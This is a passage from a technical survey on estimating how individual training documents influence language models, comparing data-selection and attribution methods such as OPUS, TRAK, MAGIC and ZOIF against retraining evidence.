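where $H_R$ is again the Hessian of the reference loss. With only $z$ in the batch, this is the two-term expansion of the probe score. With several near-copies of $z$ in the batch, the subtracted term grows and each copy gets less credit. This version needs a second backward pass, which roughly doubled the training time.

On GPT-2, the first-order approximation of a training step's effect was generally within 10 per cent, and the second-order approximation within 4 per cent. But these were ordinary training steps, in which each document contributes a small part of the parameter update. A *MATES* probe takes a whole step on one document, so the first-order estimate should be less accurate there.

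The estimate also needs extra forward and backward passes unless the model is already training on the document, in which case it adds almost no compute. A selection method has to score documents that it may reject, and each of those needs its own forward and backward pass. GREATS, also from 2024, uses the layer shortcut to score a set of candidates at every training step. It assumes that the optimizer is plain gradient descent and typically picks the best candidates greedily.

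### Scores that include the optimizer

Adam rescales every entry of the gradient matrix by its own factor. The result usually can't be written as a product of two vectors, so the shortcut no longer works directly. Wang, Mittal and colleagues therefore compute scores as if the optimizer were plain gradient descent. When the preconditioner is the same for all candidates, however, one can apply it to the reference gradient instead:

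$$g_R^\top (P_t\, g_z) = (P_t\, g_R)^\top g_z$$

The rescaling then happens once per step rather than once per document.

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues build the optimizer into the score in *OPUS*. For AdamW they use the fixed diagonal preconditioner described earlier. Muon is harder to handle, because it changes each update matrix so that all its singular values (the amounts by which it stretches different directions) are close to 1, and this depends on the whole matrix. They fix the transformation at the start of the step and apply it to every candidate as a matrix multiplication. If $u_z = P_t g_z$ is the rescaled gradient, the score is

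$$\eta\, u_z^\top g_R - \eta^2\, u_z^\top \sum_{j \in \text{chosen}} u_j$$

The second term penalizes a candidate for resembling documents already chosen for the batch. It should contain the Hessian of the reference loss, but Wang, Ouyang and colleagues replace that with the identity matrix, as GREATS does. This treats the curvature as 1 in every direction, so the strength of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. They then draw documents at random, with higher-scoring documents more likely to be chosen.

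To save memory, *OPUS* compresses each layer's gradient with CountSketch, which adds each entry, with a random sign, to a randomly chosen one of 8,192 sums. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.7 per cent extra computation, whereas a direct implementation made training over 3.5 times slower. Part of the saving comes from scoring only the first 512 tokens of each sequence. That was about 8 per cent of the text for one model, trained on sequences of 6,144 tokens, and 2 per cent for the other, trained on sequences of 24,576. Scoring 512 tokens would save less computation with shorter sequences, which may help explain the much larger slowdown that Fan and Jaggi measured.

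The comparison with GREATS gives evidence on whether the optimizer matters. The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks after training on 30 billion FineWeb tokens, for models with 774 million (Large) and 1.5 billion (XL) parameters.

| Model and optimizer | Random | GREATS | OPUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 39.67 | 41.43 |
| GPT-2 XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 39.25 | 41.01 |
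| GPT-2 Large, Muon | 39.72 | 39.41 | 40.25 |
| GPT-2 XL, Muon | 40.29 | 39.23 | 41.75 |

GREATS did worse than random selection in three of the four settings, and *OPUS* did better in all four. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues take this as support for matching the score to the optimizer. But the two methods also sample differently, and no experiment ran *OPUS* without the preconditioner.

For GPT-2 XL with Muon, most of the gain of *OPUS* over random selection comes from one benchmark, WSC, a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on WSC rose from 36.5 to 48.1 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On the other nine benchmarks, the average is 40.7 for random selection and 41.0 for *OPUS*. A variant that always took the top-scoring documents averaged 40.9 on those nine, and another, with a reference set not chosen to resemble the benchmarks, averaged 41.4.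 The lead over GREATS depends less on WSC and is still 1.7 points without it.

*OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) compares five optimizers more systematically. At each step it scores a set of sequences and trains on half of them. It uses the score from *OPUS* and transforms $g_z$ according to the optimizer. AdamW divides each entry by the square root of its average squared gradient. AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average to Adam, gives the same score as AdamW. Sophia divides by an estimate of the curvature along each parameter. Lion uses only the sign of each entry of the update, and D-Muon is a version of Muon.

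They argue that the benefit grows with how much the scores differ. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the better half averages $0.80\sigma$ above the mean, so choosing that half lowers the loss by about $0.80\sigma$ more than choosing at random.

Lion, for example, takes the sign of a weighted average of stored momentum and the new gradient. With a weight of 0.9 on the momentum, a document changes the sign of a parameter's update only if its gradient has the opposite sign to the momentum and is more than nine times as large. Most documents therefore produce almost the same update and score.

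The reductions in loss on five target tasks, compared with ordinary training for the same number of steps, roughly fit this account:

| Optimizer | 124M model | 720M model |
|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| D-Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

Each result comes from a single run, so the differences of about 0.02 may be noise. The theory predicts a wider spread of scores for AdamW than for plain gradient descent, but this doesn't explain the ranking, since multiplying every score by ten would also widen the spread without changing the order.

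A more informative experiment varied the training optimizer and the scoring optimizer separately. For models trained with AdamW, AdamW scores gave the lowest loss, and scores based on Sophia or Lion barely improved on training without data selection. For models trained with D-Muon, AdamW scores were again the best, and even plain gradient products beat the scores designed for D-Muon.

This conflicts with the conclusion in *OPUS* that the score should match the optimizer. One possible reason is that Fan and colleagues used a simplified version of the Muon transformation, which they acknowledge can distinguish documents that the ideal version treats as identical. The experiment can't show whether the scoring rule itself is poor or only this approximation of it. For AdamW, the two papers agree that including the optimizer helps.

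The gains also disappeared when ordinary training could use as many tokens as the selection method read. Ordinary training then did better for all five optimizers, so selection reduced the number of optimizer steps but not the amount of computation.

### Keeping the curvature

All the scores so far ignore the Hessian of the training loss, so they cannot tell whether other documents will soon undo an effect. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, restores some of this information after random projection. If $\varphi_z$ is the compressed gradient of document $z$ and the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of all the training documents, the score is

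$$\hat{s}(z) = \varphi_R^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \varphi_z$$

multiplied by a factor for how poorly the model still predicts $z$. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ adds up products of gradients, a common substitute for the Hessian. With 8,192 numbers per document it has 67 million entries, small enough to invert, while the full Hessian of a one-billion-parameter model has $10^{18}$. But each compressed number mixes many parameters, so TRAK cannot recover every direction of low curvature. It also averages over several trained models to reduce the effect of random seeds, which multiplies the work.

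DsDm brought this approach to pretraining data selection in 2024. It estimates how much each document changes the loss on target tasks, assumes that these effects are additive, and keeps the documents estimated to lower the loss most. The estimates come from a separate, fully trained model, so the ranking doesn't change as the main model learns. *MATES* was partly a response to this limitation.

A different approach uses the structure of the layers. In the layer described above, each gradient is $ab^\top$. If inputs and output gradients vary independently of each other, the curvature of the layer splits into two small matrices: $A$, the average of $aa^\top$, and $B$, the average of $bb^\top$. The influence within the layer is then

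$$(a'^\top A^{-1} a)(b'^\top B^{-1} b)$$

This is the earlier shortcut with a curvature correction inside each inner product. In the numerical example, suppose the corpus gives $A$ diagonal entries of 4 and 1 and zeros elsewhere, and $B$ is the identity. The first factor then falls from 4 to 2.5, which lowers the score from 8 to 5. This happens because the first input is large in many other documents, and training on them constrains its weights more tightly. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $A$ and $B$ have 34 million entries in total, while the exact Hessian would have 280 trillion.

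*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used a refined version called EK-FAC, which remeasures the curvature along the principal directions of $A$ and $B$. EK-FAC still ignores curvature between layers. Each new search also requires recomputing the gradient for every candidate, unless the gradients are stored.

Later methods made storage practical. LoGra compresses $a$ and $b$ separately before multiplying them. Reducing each to 64 numbers, for example, shrinks a layer's gradient from 16.8 million entries to 4,096 without ever forming the full gradient. One can then compute the curvature in the compressed space, as in TRAK. TrackStar, published in 2025, combines compression and curvature with a correction for the optimizer's average squared gradients, and scales every gradient to the same length. Because of this scaling, its scores, like those of LESS, don't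 measure the size of a document's effect.

These methods suit a finished model, where one set of stored gradients can be reused to trace many outputs to the texts that shaped them. During pretraining data selection, the model keeps changing, so each new checkpoint requires new gradients for the entire pool.

### Training on the reference set instead

The first-order estimate is symmetric: swapping the document and the reference set leaves $\eta\, g_R^\top g_z$ unchanged. Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari (2026), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, use this to reverse the probe. Instead of training on each document and measuring the reference loss, they train on the reference set and measure the loss on each document. If $\theta_R$ denotes the parameters after a step on the reference set, then

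$$L_R(\theta) - L_R(\theta_z) \approx \eta\, g_R^\top g_z \approx \ell(z;\theta) - \ell(z;\theta_R)$$

where $\theta_z$ are the parameters after a step on $z$. In the two-parameter example, a step on the reference set with a learning rate of 0.05 moves both parameters by −0.05. The loss on A falls by 0.05 and the loss on B by 0.025, just as the direct probe predicts to first order.

Apart from the shared training on the reference set, the reversed probe needs two forward passes per document, one before that training and one after. These take about $4Nd$ operations instead of $6Nd + 2Nr$, or about 13 times fewer with 1,024-token documents and 23,000 reference tokens. Unlike single-document training steps, forward passes also run efficiently in large batches. Even so, scoring a whole pool would take 3.3 times as many operations as pretraining on a selected fifth of it, so a developer would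 still need a small model to predict most of the scores.

The two probes differ beyond first order. A direct probe can overshoot when a document has a large gradient. In the reversed probe, all documents share one step along the averaged reference gradient, so an unusual document can't cause a large step. Stored momentum is a bigger problem in the reversed probe because it changes each document's loss differently, whereas in a direct probe it adds the same amount to every score. Scores would rise most for documents that resemble recent training batches. Anyone who applies the method midway through pretraining should clear the momentum first, or subtract the change in each document's loss after a step with a zero gradient.

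Jain and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning. They trained a model on a small random part of the pool. After each pass over that part, they trained a copy on 1,024 reference examples at a tenth of the learning rate and recorded how the losses on the remaining examples changed. They averaged these changes over four passes. For the final selection, they took half the examples from the top of the ranking and half at random. They also chose equal numbers from ten length groups, because short examples had noisier scores and tended to reach the top.

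In five instruction-tuning experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each repeated ten times, the selected data gave a lower test loss than random data. The method also beat LESS in four of the five. One of its scoring rules uses the absolute change in loss, so a rise in an example's loss scores as high as an equal fall, although the derivation implies that a rise indicates harm. The success of that rule is evidence that the affected examples are relevant, but weaker evidence that the method estimates the probe score.

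### Influence functions from forward passes alone

The reversed probe still needs a backward pass on the reference set, and it ignores curvature. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, remove the backward pass and offer several ways to put curvature back. Their method has three stages:

1. Nudge the parameters in 30 random directions and estimate the reference gradient from the resulting changes in loss.
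2. Find a direction $v \approx H^{-1} g_R$ by solving an optimization problem, again using only forward passes.
3. Measure each document's loss at the current parameters and after a small move along $v$.

With $\alpha$ as the size of the move, the score is proportional to

$$\frac{\ell(z;\theta + \alpha v) - \ell(z;\theta)}{\alpha} \approx g_z^\top H^{-1} g_R$$

Without the curvature, $v$ is the estimated reference gradient, and the last stage is a reversed probe with the sign of the step changed. An earlier method, Mirrored Influence (2024), also scored training examples by their forward losses but used exact gradients for the reference set.

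Avoiding gradients mainly saves memory, because a backward pass has to keep intermediate results from every layer. For Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, peak memory in the second stage fell from 34.4 to 13.3 gigabytes. Scoring 200,000 candidates took 40 hours instead of 43, but the first two stages took about four hours instead of a few minutes, so the total times were nearly equal.

Random nudges estimate a gradient poorly when it has many entries. According to the error formula in *ZOIF*, the error would be about six times as long as a typical example's gradient with a million trainable parameters, 1,000 reference examples and 30 directions per example. He et al. argue that the relevant curvature lies in far fewer dimensions, and they prove a better bound for nudges confined to those dimensions.

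They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 10,000 selected examples and averaged its scores on three benchmarks over three runs:

| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| ZOIF, diagonal curvature | 51.97 ± 0.32 |
| ZOIF, no curvature | 51.71 ± 0.44 |
| LESS | 51.68 ± 0.23 |
| ZOIF, curvature by optimization | 50.88 ± 0.76 |
| TRAK | 50.61 ± 0.84 |
| Random | 49.70 ± 0.37 |
| Exact gradients, no curvature | 47.86 ± 1.77 |

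Keeping the curvature made no clear difference here. More surprisingly, noisy gradient estimates gave a better result than exact gradients when both were used in the formula without curvature. If influence determines how useful data is, a more accurate estimate of it should not select worse data, so the benchmark results are weak evidence of how accurately each method estimates influence. Most of the variation came from SQuAD, a reading test on which scores ranged from 67 to 78. All the selections lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with the original model.

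### How closely the scores agree

*On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared one-step scores with gradient products and with an in-context score, which requires no gradients or training. The in-context score measures how often putting a document in the prompt raises the probability of the correct answer to a test question. It is based on theoretical work suggesting that a simplified attention layer handles examples in its prompt much as a gradient step would.

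The experiment used 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset as the reference set and ranked several kinds of training text. The pretraining text was 25,000 sequences, all 256 tokens long. Each cell gives the Spearman correlation first for Pythia-1B and then for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training text | One-step and gradient product | One-step and in-context | Gradient product and in-context |
|---|---|---|---|
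| Alpaca instructions | 0.78, 0.57 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.73, 0.54 |
| Questions | 0.78, 0.87 | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Questions about a text | 0.86, 0.88 | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.21, 0.13 |
| Pretraining text | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.07, 0.12 |

For pretraining text, in-context scores are almost unrelated to the other two. A model can learn from a web page that would not be a useful example to place before an instruction. In-context scores also save limited computation, because the model still has to process every reference example for each document.

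The correlation of about 0.64 between one-step scores and gradient products on pretraining text is lower than the theory suggests. The way Jiao and colleagues defined the one-step score is a more likely cause than overshooting, which should have been negligible at a learning rate of only 0.00002. They counted how many of the 100 reference examples improved, so a tiny improvement counted as much as a large one, and only 101 different scores were possible. Scores based on the average loss would probably agree more closely with the gradient products.

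Jiao and colleagues call the gradient product an influence function, but they leave out the Hessian, so their results don't show how well a one-step score agrees with an estimate that includes curvature. Wang, Mittal and colleagues come closer to testing that agreement. They had GPT-4 write new texts of decreasing similarity to a training document. With each text as the reference, they checked where the original document ranked among about 320,000 training documents. For heavily paraphrased versions, its average rank was 32 with first-order scores summed over training and 39 with an influence function. For new texts on a similar topic, the ranks were 146 and 292, compared with 20,917 for a method based on shared words.

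The summed one-step scores look better if we assume the original should rank first. That assumption is reasonable for a paraphrase but not for a new story on the same topic, where other documents may have more influence. Both methods clearly detect more than shared vocabulary, but the test can't show which one better predicts the effect of training.

The table below gives the compute required, in the same notation as before, with $N$ parameters, $d$ document tokens and $r$ reference tokens. It excludes work that all documents share. With LoRA, a forward and backward pass takes somewhat less than $6Nd$.

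| Method | Curvature kept | Optimizer kept | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | Reference loss only | Actual step | $6Nd + 2Nr$ |
| TracIn | None | None | $6Nd$ per checkpoint |
| LESS | None | Adam's rescaling | $6Nd$ per checkpoint, plus a stored vector |
| *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, first order | None | None | Little extra if the document is in the batch |
| GREATS | Identity, in the penalty for similar documents | None | $6Nd$ |
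| *OPUS* | Identity, in the same penalty | AdamW or Muon, approximated | Forward and backward pass on 512 tokens |
| *OptiSelect* | Identity, in the same penalty | Any of five, approximated | $6Nd$ |
| TRAK, DsDm | Gradient products after compression | None | $6Nd$ per model, plus a stored vector |
| EK-FAC | Two factors per layer | None | $6Nd$ per search |
| LoGra | Gradient products after compression | None | $6Nd$, plus a stored vector |
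| TrackStar | Gradient products after compression | Average squared gradients | $6Nd$, plus a stored vector |
| *ToV* | None | Whichever takes the reference step | $4Nd$ |
| *ZOIF* | None, diagonal, by blocks or by optimization | None | $4Nd$ |
| In-context score | None | None | At least $2Nd + 2Nr$ |

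## Evidence from retraining

The most direct way to check an influence score is to retrain the model without the document. Retraining needs no assumptions about curvature, convergence or the optimizer, so researchers use it as the ground truth for faster methods. But the check fails in practice for one document in a pretraining corpus, because removing one document among millions usually changes the loss by far less than changing the random seed does. The seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data end with slightly different losses if their seeds differ.

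### How much identical runs differ

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, measured this noise in fine-tuning. They used variants of LESS to choose 1,000 examples from a pool of school mathematics problems and general instructions, then fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on each selection. They trained on four of these selections with three seeds each. Accuracy on GSM8K varied by 5.9 to 8.9 percentage points between runs on the same 1,000 examples, with a pooled standard deviation of 4.25 points.

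Noise between training runs makes Su and colleagues' main comparison less certain. Recomputing every gradient gave an average accuracy 4.3 points higher than a faster version that reuses old gradients, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.0 to 5.5, but that interval reflects only the choice of test questions. If each run has a standard deviation of 4.25 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. They therefore did extra training, and the faster version scored lower in all six pairs of runs. Those pairs cover two of the three pools of examples, and the faster version had scored higher on the third.

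*Signal and Noise* includes experiments on 20 pretrained models with a billion parameters each, ten differing only in their initial parameters and ten only in the order of their data. The benchmarks on which these models varied most were largely the ones on which a single model's score changed most between its last few checkpoints. On ARC-Challenge, a harder companion to ARC-Easy, accuracy ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise explained 82 per cent of the variance in the noise from initial parameters and 86 per cent of the variance in the noise from data order. A developer can therefore identify the noisy benchmarks from a single run. The size of the noise between runs is less certain, because the correlation would be just as high if runs always varied twice as much as checkpoints.

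### How many runs one document would take

Suppose we train $n$ models with a document and $n$ without it, and that each result has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To detect a true effect of size $\delta$ four times out of five, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, we need about

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

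pairs of runs. With the 4.25 points that Su and colleagues measured, the numbers are:

| True effect on GSM8K accuracy | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|
| 4.3 points | 16 |
| 1 point | 284 |
| 0.1 points | about 28,400 |

The effect of a single pretraining document is much harder to measure. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. If training on the 25.6 million texts of a *MATES* run lowers the loss to 3, the average text accounts for a drop of 0.0000003. Leaving out a typical text would probably raise the loss by even less, because most of the drop happens early in training and later texts repeat much of what the model has already learned. If changing the seed shifts the loss by 0.003, the noise is 10,000 times as large as the average drop, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 1.6 billion pairs of runs.

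Using the same seed for both runs in a pair reduces the noise as long as their results stay correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, a tenth as many pairs would be enough. With fully deterministic software, a single pair gives the exact effect of the document, but only for that seed.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, make the noise part of the definition of influence. Imagine that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to leave a document out, trains a model, and shows an observer only the model's loss on a test example. The document is influential to the extent that the observer can tell which way the coin fell. If $\alpha$ is the observer's rate of false alarms and $\beta$ the rate of missed removals, the influence is

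$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a share into a position on the bell curve. When $\mu = 1$, an observer who accepts 5 per cent false alarms detects 26 per cent of removals. At $\mu = 0.0001$, the figure is 5.001 per cent, hardly better than guessing. If the losses with and without the document follow bell curves of equal width, $\mu$ is simply $\delta/\sigma$, and the number of pairs needed is $15.7/\mu^2$.

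Two documents with the same average effect can matter differently to a developer. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one document always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. A developer who trains once will probably gain only from removing the first document, but one who trains many models and keeps the best gains more from removing the second. Panda and colleagues argue that a single number is still enough in practice, because training consists of many similar steps whose combined effect approaches a bell curve.

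Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrained models. The algorithm instead uses gradients from one training run, plus an auxiliary model that helps remove trends. At regular intervals, it compares the test gradient with the gradients of batches that do and do not include the document. It treats these comparisons as samples from the two distributions, computes $\mu$ at every threshold for telling them apart, and keeps the value with the largest magnitude.

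Panda and colleagues hid 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden in a fine-tuning set for Llama-3.1-8B. Their method ranked over 60 per cent of these among the most influential fifth of the data, compared with 44 per cent for LESS. Its scores also varied less across three seeds. The variation relative to the mean, averaged over all the data, was 64 per cent lower than with LESS. Part of that stability may come from the search for the largest $\mu$, which pushes scores away from zero and so makes the relative variation look smaller. Finding planted examples also doesn't test whether a method can predict the loss after a deletion, and scores that are stable across seeds can still predict that loss badly.

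### Learning from random subsets

Ilyas and colleagues introduced the standard way round the noise in 2022 with *datamodels*. They train many models on random subsets of the data and regress the loss on which documents each subset contained:

$$L_R(\theta_D) \approx b - \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i$$

Here $\theta_D$ are the parameters after training on subset $D$, $b$ is a constant, and $\tau_i$ is the contribution of document $i$, which is positive if the document helps. Yu and colleagues used the same kind of regression to divide the effect of a 16-document batch among its documents, but in a datamodel each measurement comes from a whole training run.

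If every subset contains half of the documents, each document is present in half of the runs. With $m$ runs, its estimated contribution has a standard error of about $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Detecting one document's effect therefore takes as many runs as before, but the same runs can be used for every document. Here $\sigma$ also includes variation due to the other documents in each subset, which the regression can partly remove. The approach works for small datasets and small models, but in a pretraining corpus the contribution of a single document is still too small to measure.

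Retrained subsets are more useful for testing other estimators. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) is the Spearman correlation between the losses that an estimator predicts for a new set of random subsets and the losses that retraining gives. For each subset, the prediction is the sum of the scores of its documents. Suppose an estimator gives document A a score of 0.03, B 0.01, C 0.02 and D −0.01, and we retrain on five pairs of documents:

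| Documents in the run | Predicted reduction in loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.05 | 3.01 |
| A and B | 0.04 | 3.00 |
| B and C | 0.03 | 3.03 |
| A and D | 0.02 | 3.04 |
| C and D | 0.01 | 3.05 |

The prediction ranks the run on A and C first and the run on A and B second, but the run on A and B reached the lowest loss and the run on A and C came second. The other three are in the right order. The LDS is $1 - \frac{6(1+1)}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$. A score of 1 means the two orders agree perfectly, and 0 means they have no relation. Researchers usually calculate the LDS separately for each test example and then report the mean or median.

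Seed noise limits the score that even a perfect estimator can reach. If the real differences between subsets have a standard deviation of $s$ and the seed adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best possible correlation is about $s/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. This is 0.71 when $\sigma$ equals $s$ and 0.2 when $\sigma$ is five times as large. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) report a best LDS of 0.21 for TRAK on ImageNet, an image dataset, and attribute the low score to both the estimator and the randomness of training. A low LDS may therefore reflect noisy measurements as much as a poor estimator, unless the experiment averages several runs per subset or fixes the seed.

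### Estimating influence within a fixed run

Bae and colleagues found that influence functions often match retraining poorly because the retrained network reaches a different solution or trains for longer. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, avoids both problems by fixing the initial parameters, the order of the data and the number of steps. The final reference loss then depends only on the weight of each document. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each document's weight by working backwards through all the optimizer steps, much as backpropagation does through the layers of a network. This does not require training to converge, and the derivative includes the effects of later training. However, using it to predict the effect of removing a document still assumes that the loss changes linearly as the document's weight falls from one to zero.

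In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on language models as they learned arithmetic. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on generated problems. The problems came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, written procedures and lines of code. The reference set required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in training.

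MAGIC failed over a complete run of the smaller model. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step it passed back through. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4 per cent compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, beyond the single-precision limit of about $10^{38}$, so 44.7 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative kept all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. Each LDS comes from 12 retrained subsets, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

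The method worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model and trained each for 100 steps on 25,600 new documents of 512 tokens. They repeated each stretch 48 times, leaving out a random 1 per cent of the documents each time. The median LDS was 0.99 for three checkpoints and 0.86 for the fourth, when the model was just beginning to solve the problems. In the smaller model, with 256 documents per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. The straight-line prediction is accurate for small removals over a short time, but in this setting it stopped being useful within a few hundred steps.

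Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution*, measured the effect of a single example by leaving it out of one training step, repeating the remaining steps unchanged, and recording the difference in the final loss. The plain-descent formula from Wang, Song and colleagues approximates this difference, and Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that also tracks the optimizer's running averages. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each version's estimates and the effects measured by retraining. All the models were trained with AdamW.

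| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain-descent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

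Accounting for the optimizer improved the correlation in every case and roughly doubled it for GPT-2. A lower learning rate also helped, because each step then changes the model less and a linear approximation of the change is more accurate. The GPT-2 results are encouraging because that experiment continued the model's pretraining on ordinary text. But the GPT-2 runs lasted at most 96 steps, while a pretraining run has tens of thousands or more, often at a higher learning rate. The correlation for each language model is also based on only 50 removed examples.

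### How one-step scores compare with retraining

None of these studies compares actual one-step probes with retraining in language-model pretraining. The closest test is a baseline from Lee and colleagues, who scored each document by its gradient product at the starting checkpoint, the first-order estimate for plain gradient descent. On four training stretches of at most 100 steps with the smaller model, the LDS was 0.08, −0.08, 0.10 and −0.04. On two stretches with the larger model, it was 0.21 and 0.13. MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same retrained subsets.

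Retraining showed that the gradient products poorly predicted the effect of removing documents. They had seemed reasonable before then because they ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. A correlation between 0.1 and 0.2 would still capture a tenth to a fifth of the possible gain from selection, according to the bell-curve estimate.

A real probe might have done better than the baseline, because it would have included overshooting and used AdamW, which the results from Deng and colleagues suggest matters a great deal. But a probe, like a gradient product, doesn't account for later training steps, and a model that is just learning to calculate changes quickly over 100 steps. The baseline doesn't show how much of the error came from the optimizer and how much from later training. One could find out by probing the same documents with AdamW and comparing the scores with Lee and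 colleagues' published retraining results.

Deng and colleagues report more favorable evidence for very short horizons. In their image networks, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a training step almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, at all three learning rates. The ranking became less accurate as more training followed. They also selected training data by each candidate's predicted effect $K$ steps later. When they tried $K$ values of 2, 5, 10 and 25 on one of these networks, the best was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's lasting effect but adds more approximation error. A direct probe could also continue for several steps on ordinary batches without this approximation error, but each extra step would add computation for every document.

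### Whether a ranking survives a change of run

Even an accurate score from one run may poorly predict a document's score in another. Lee and colleagues scored the same documents in four runs that differed only in batch size, optimizer or a stabilizing constant. The correlations between the resulting rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and those between rankings from different seeds ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. If this held for pretraining in general, a document's rank would mostly reflect the run in which it was measured, and scores from one run would be almost useless for choosing data for the next.

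Scores for individual web documents may be more consistent across training runs than scores for the generated problems. The generated problems differ only in their numbers, so two worked examples teach nearly the same thing, and small random differences in training can decide which one scores higher. A news story and a list of products differ in more lasting ways. The pattern across formats was consistent between runs. Worked examples and isolated facts produced more than their share of extreme scores, both positive and negative, and web text produced less than its share while the model was learning to calculate.

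The effects of larger removals are also easier to confirm. Lee and colleagues started from the checkpoint where the model began solving problems, deleted one format at a time, and trained on the remaining data for eight passes, with three seeds per deletion. Models trained without worked examples solved none of the 200 test problems, and those trained without isolated facts solved 126, compared with an average of 148 after random deletions of the same size. Deleting written procedures lowered the average by only 4.3 problems, which is too little to distinguish from noise with three seeds. Given the variation between runs, detecting a true difference of that size would take about 18 pairs of runs.

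Luo and colleagues kept the data order fixed when they retrained their models, so reshuffling cannot explain why deleting or doubling influential fine-tuning examples had only weak effects. But when they rewrote the responses in the same examples to encourage or discourage declining to answer, the models' behavior changed strongly in the intended direction, in most cases by more than when they rewrote random examples. An influence ranking can therefore identify examples that matter for a behavior and still fail to predict the effect of removing them.

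### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Retraining a small model takes much less compute than retraining a large one, and several selection methods score data with a smaller model than the one the data is for. Jing and colleagues did this for fine-tuning, and *BLISS* does it with a proxy model. Both approaches depend on data affecting small and large models in similar ways.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested how well small models predict the effect of whole datasets on a larger model's loss. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four selected automatically, and compared the small models' losses across the datasets with those of the largest model. For a 57-million-parameter model, which used 175 times less compute than the largest, $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) was 0.99 on C4 and HellaSwag,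 0.97 on LAMBADA and TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions), 0.89 on the Pile (a mixed text corpus), and 0.65 on SQuAD. The smallest models, which used 370 times less compute, predicted losses poorly on both SQuAD and TriviaQA. On HellaSwag, small models' losses predicted the largest model's well even when the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing, which is an advantage of measuring loss rather than accuracy.

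Ten datasets as different as books, scientific papers and computer documentation are much easier to rank than individual web pages. When Khaddaj and colleagues used DsDm to select individual documents with proxies of different sizes, the benefits began to shrink once the proxy used about a quarter of the compute of the 760-million-parameter model. The selected data still beat random data at every proxy size they tried, down to 125 million parameters. Proxies could be much smaller in image classification, where TRAK scores from networks 1,000 times smaller than the target reached an LDS of 0.19 on ImageNet, compared with a best score of 0.21. Both scores are low, however, so there was little accuracy to lose by using a smaller proxy.

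The choice of benchmark also affects how well results from small experiments transfer to larger models. *Signal and Noise* measured how often a small model, with 60 million to 750 million parameters, ranked pairs drawn from 25 pretraining corpora in the same order as a one-billion-parameter model. The rankings agreed more often on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, with a correlation of 0.79. Some disagreements between small and large models may therefore come from measurement noise rather than real differences in what the models learn from the data.

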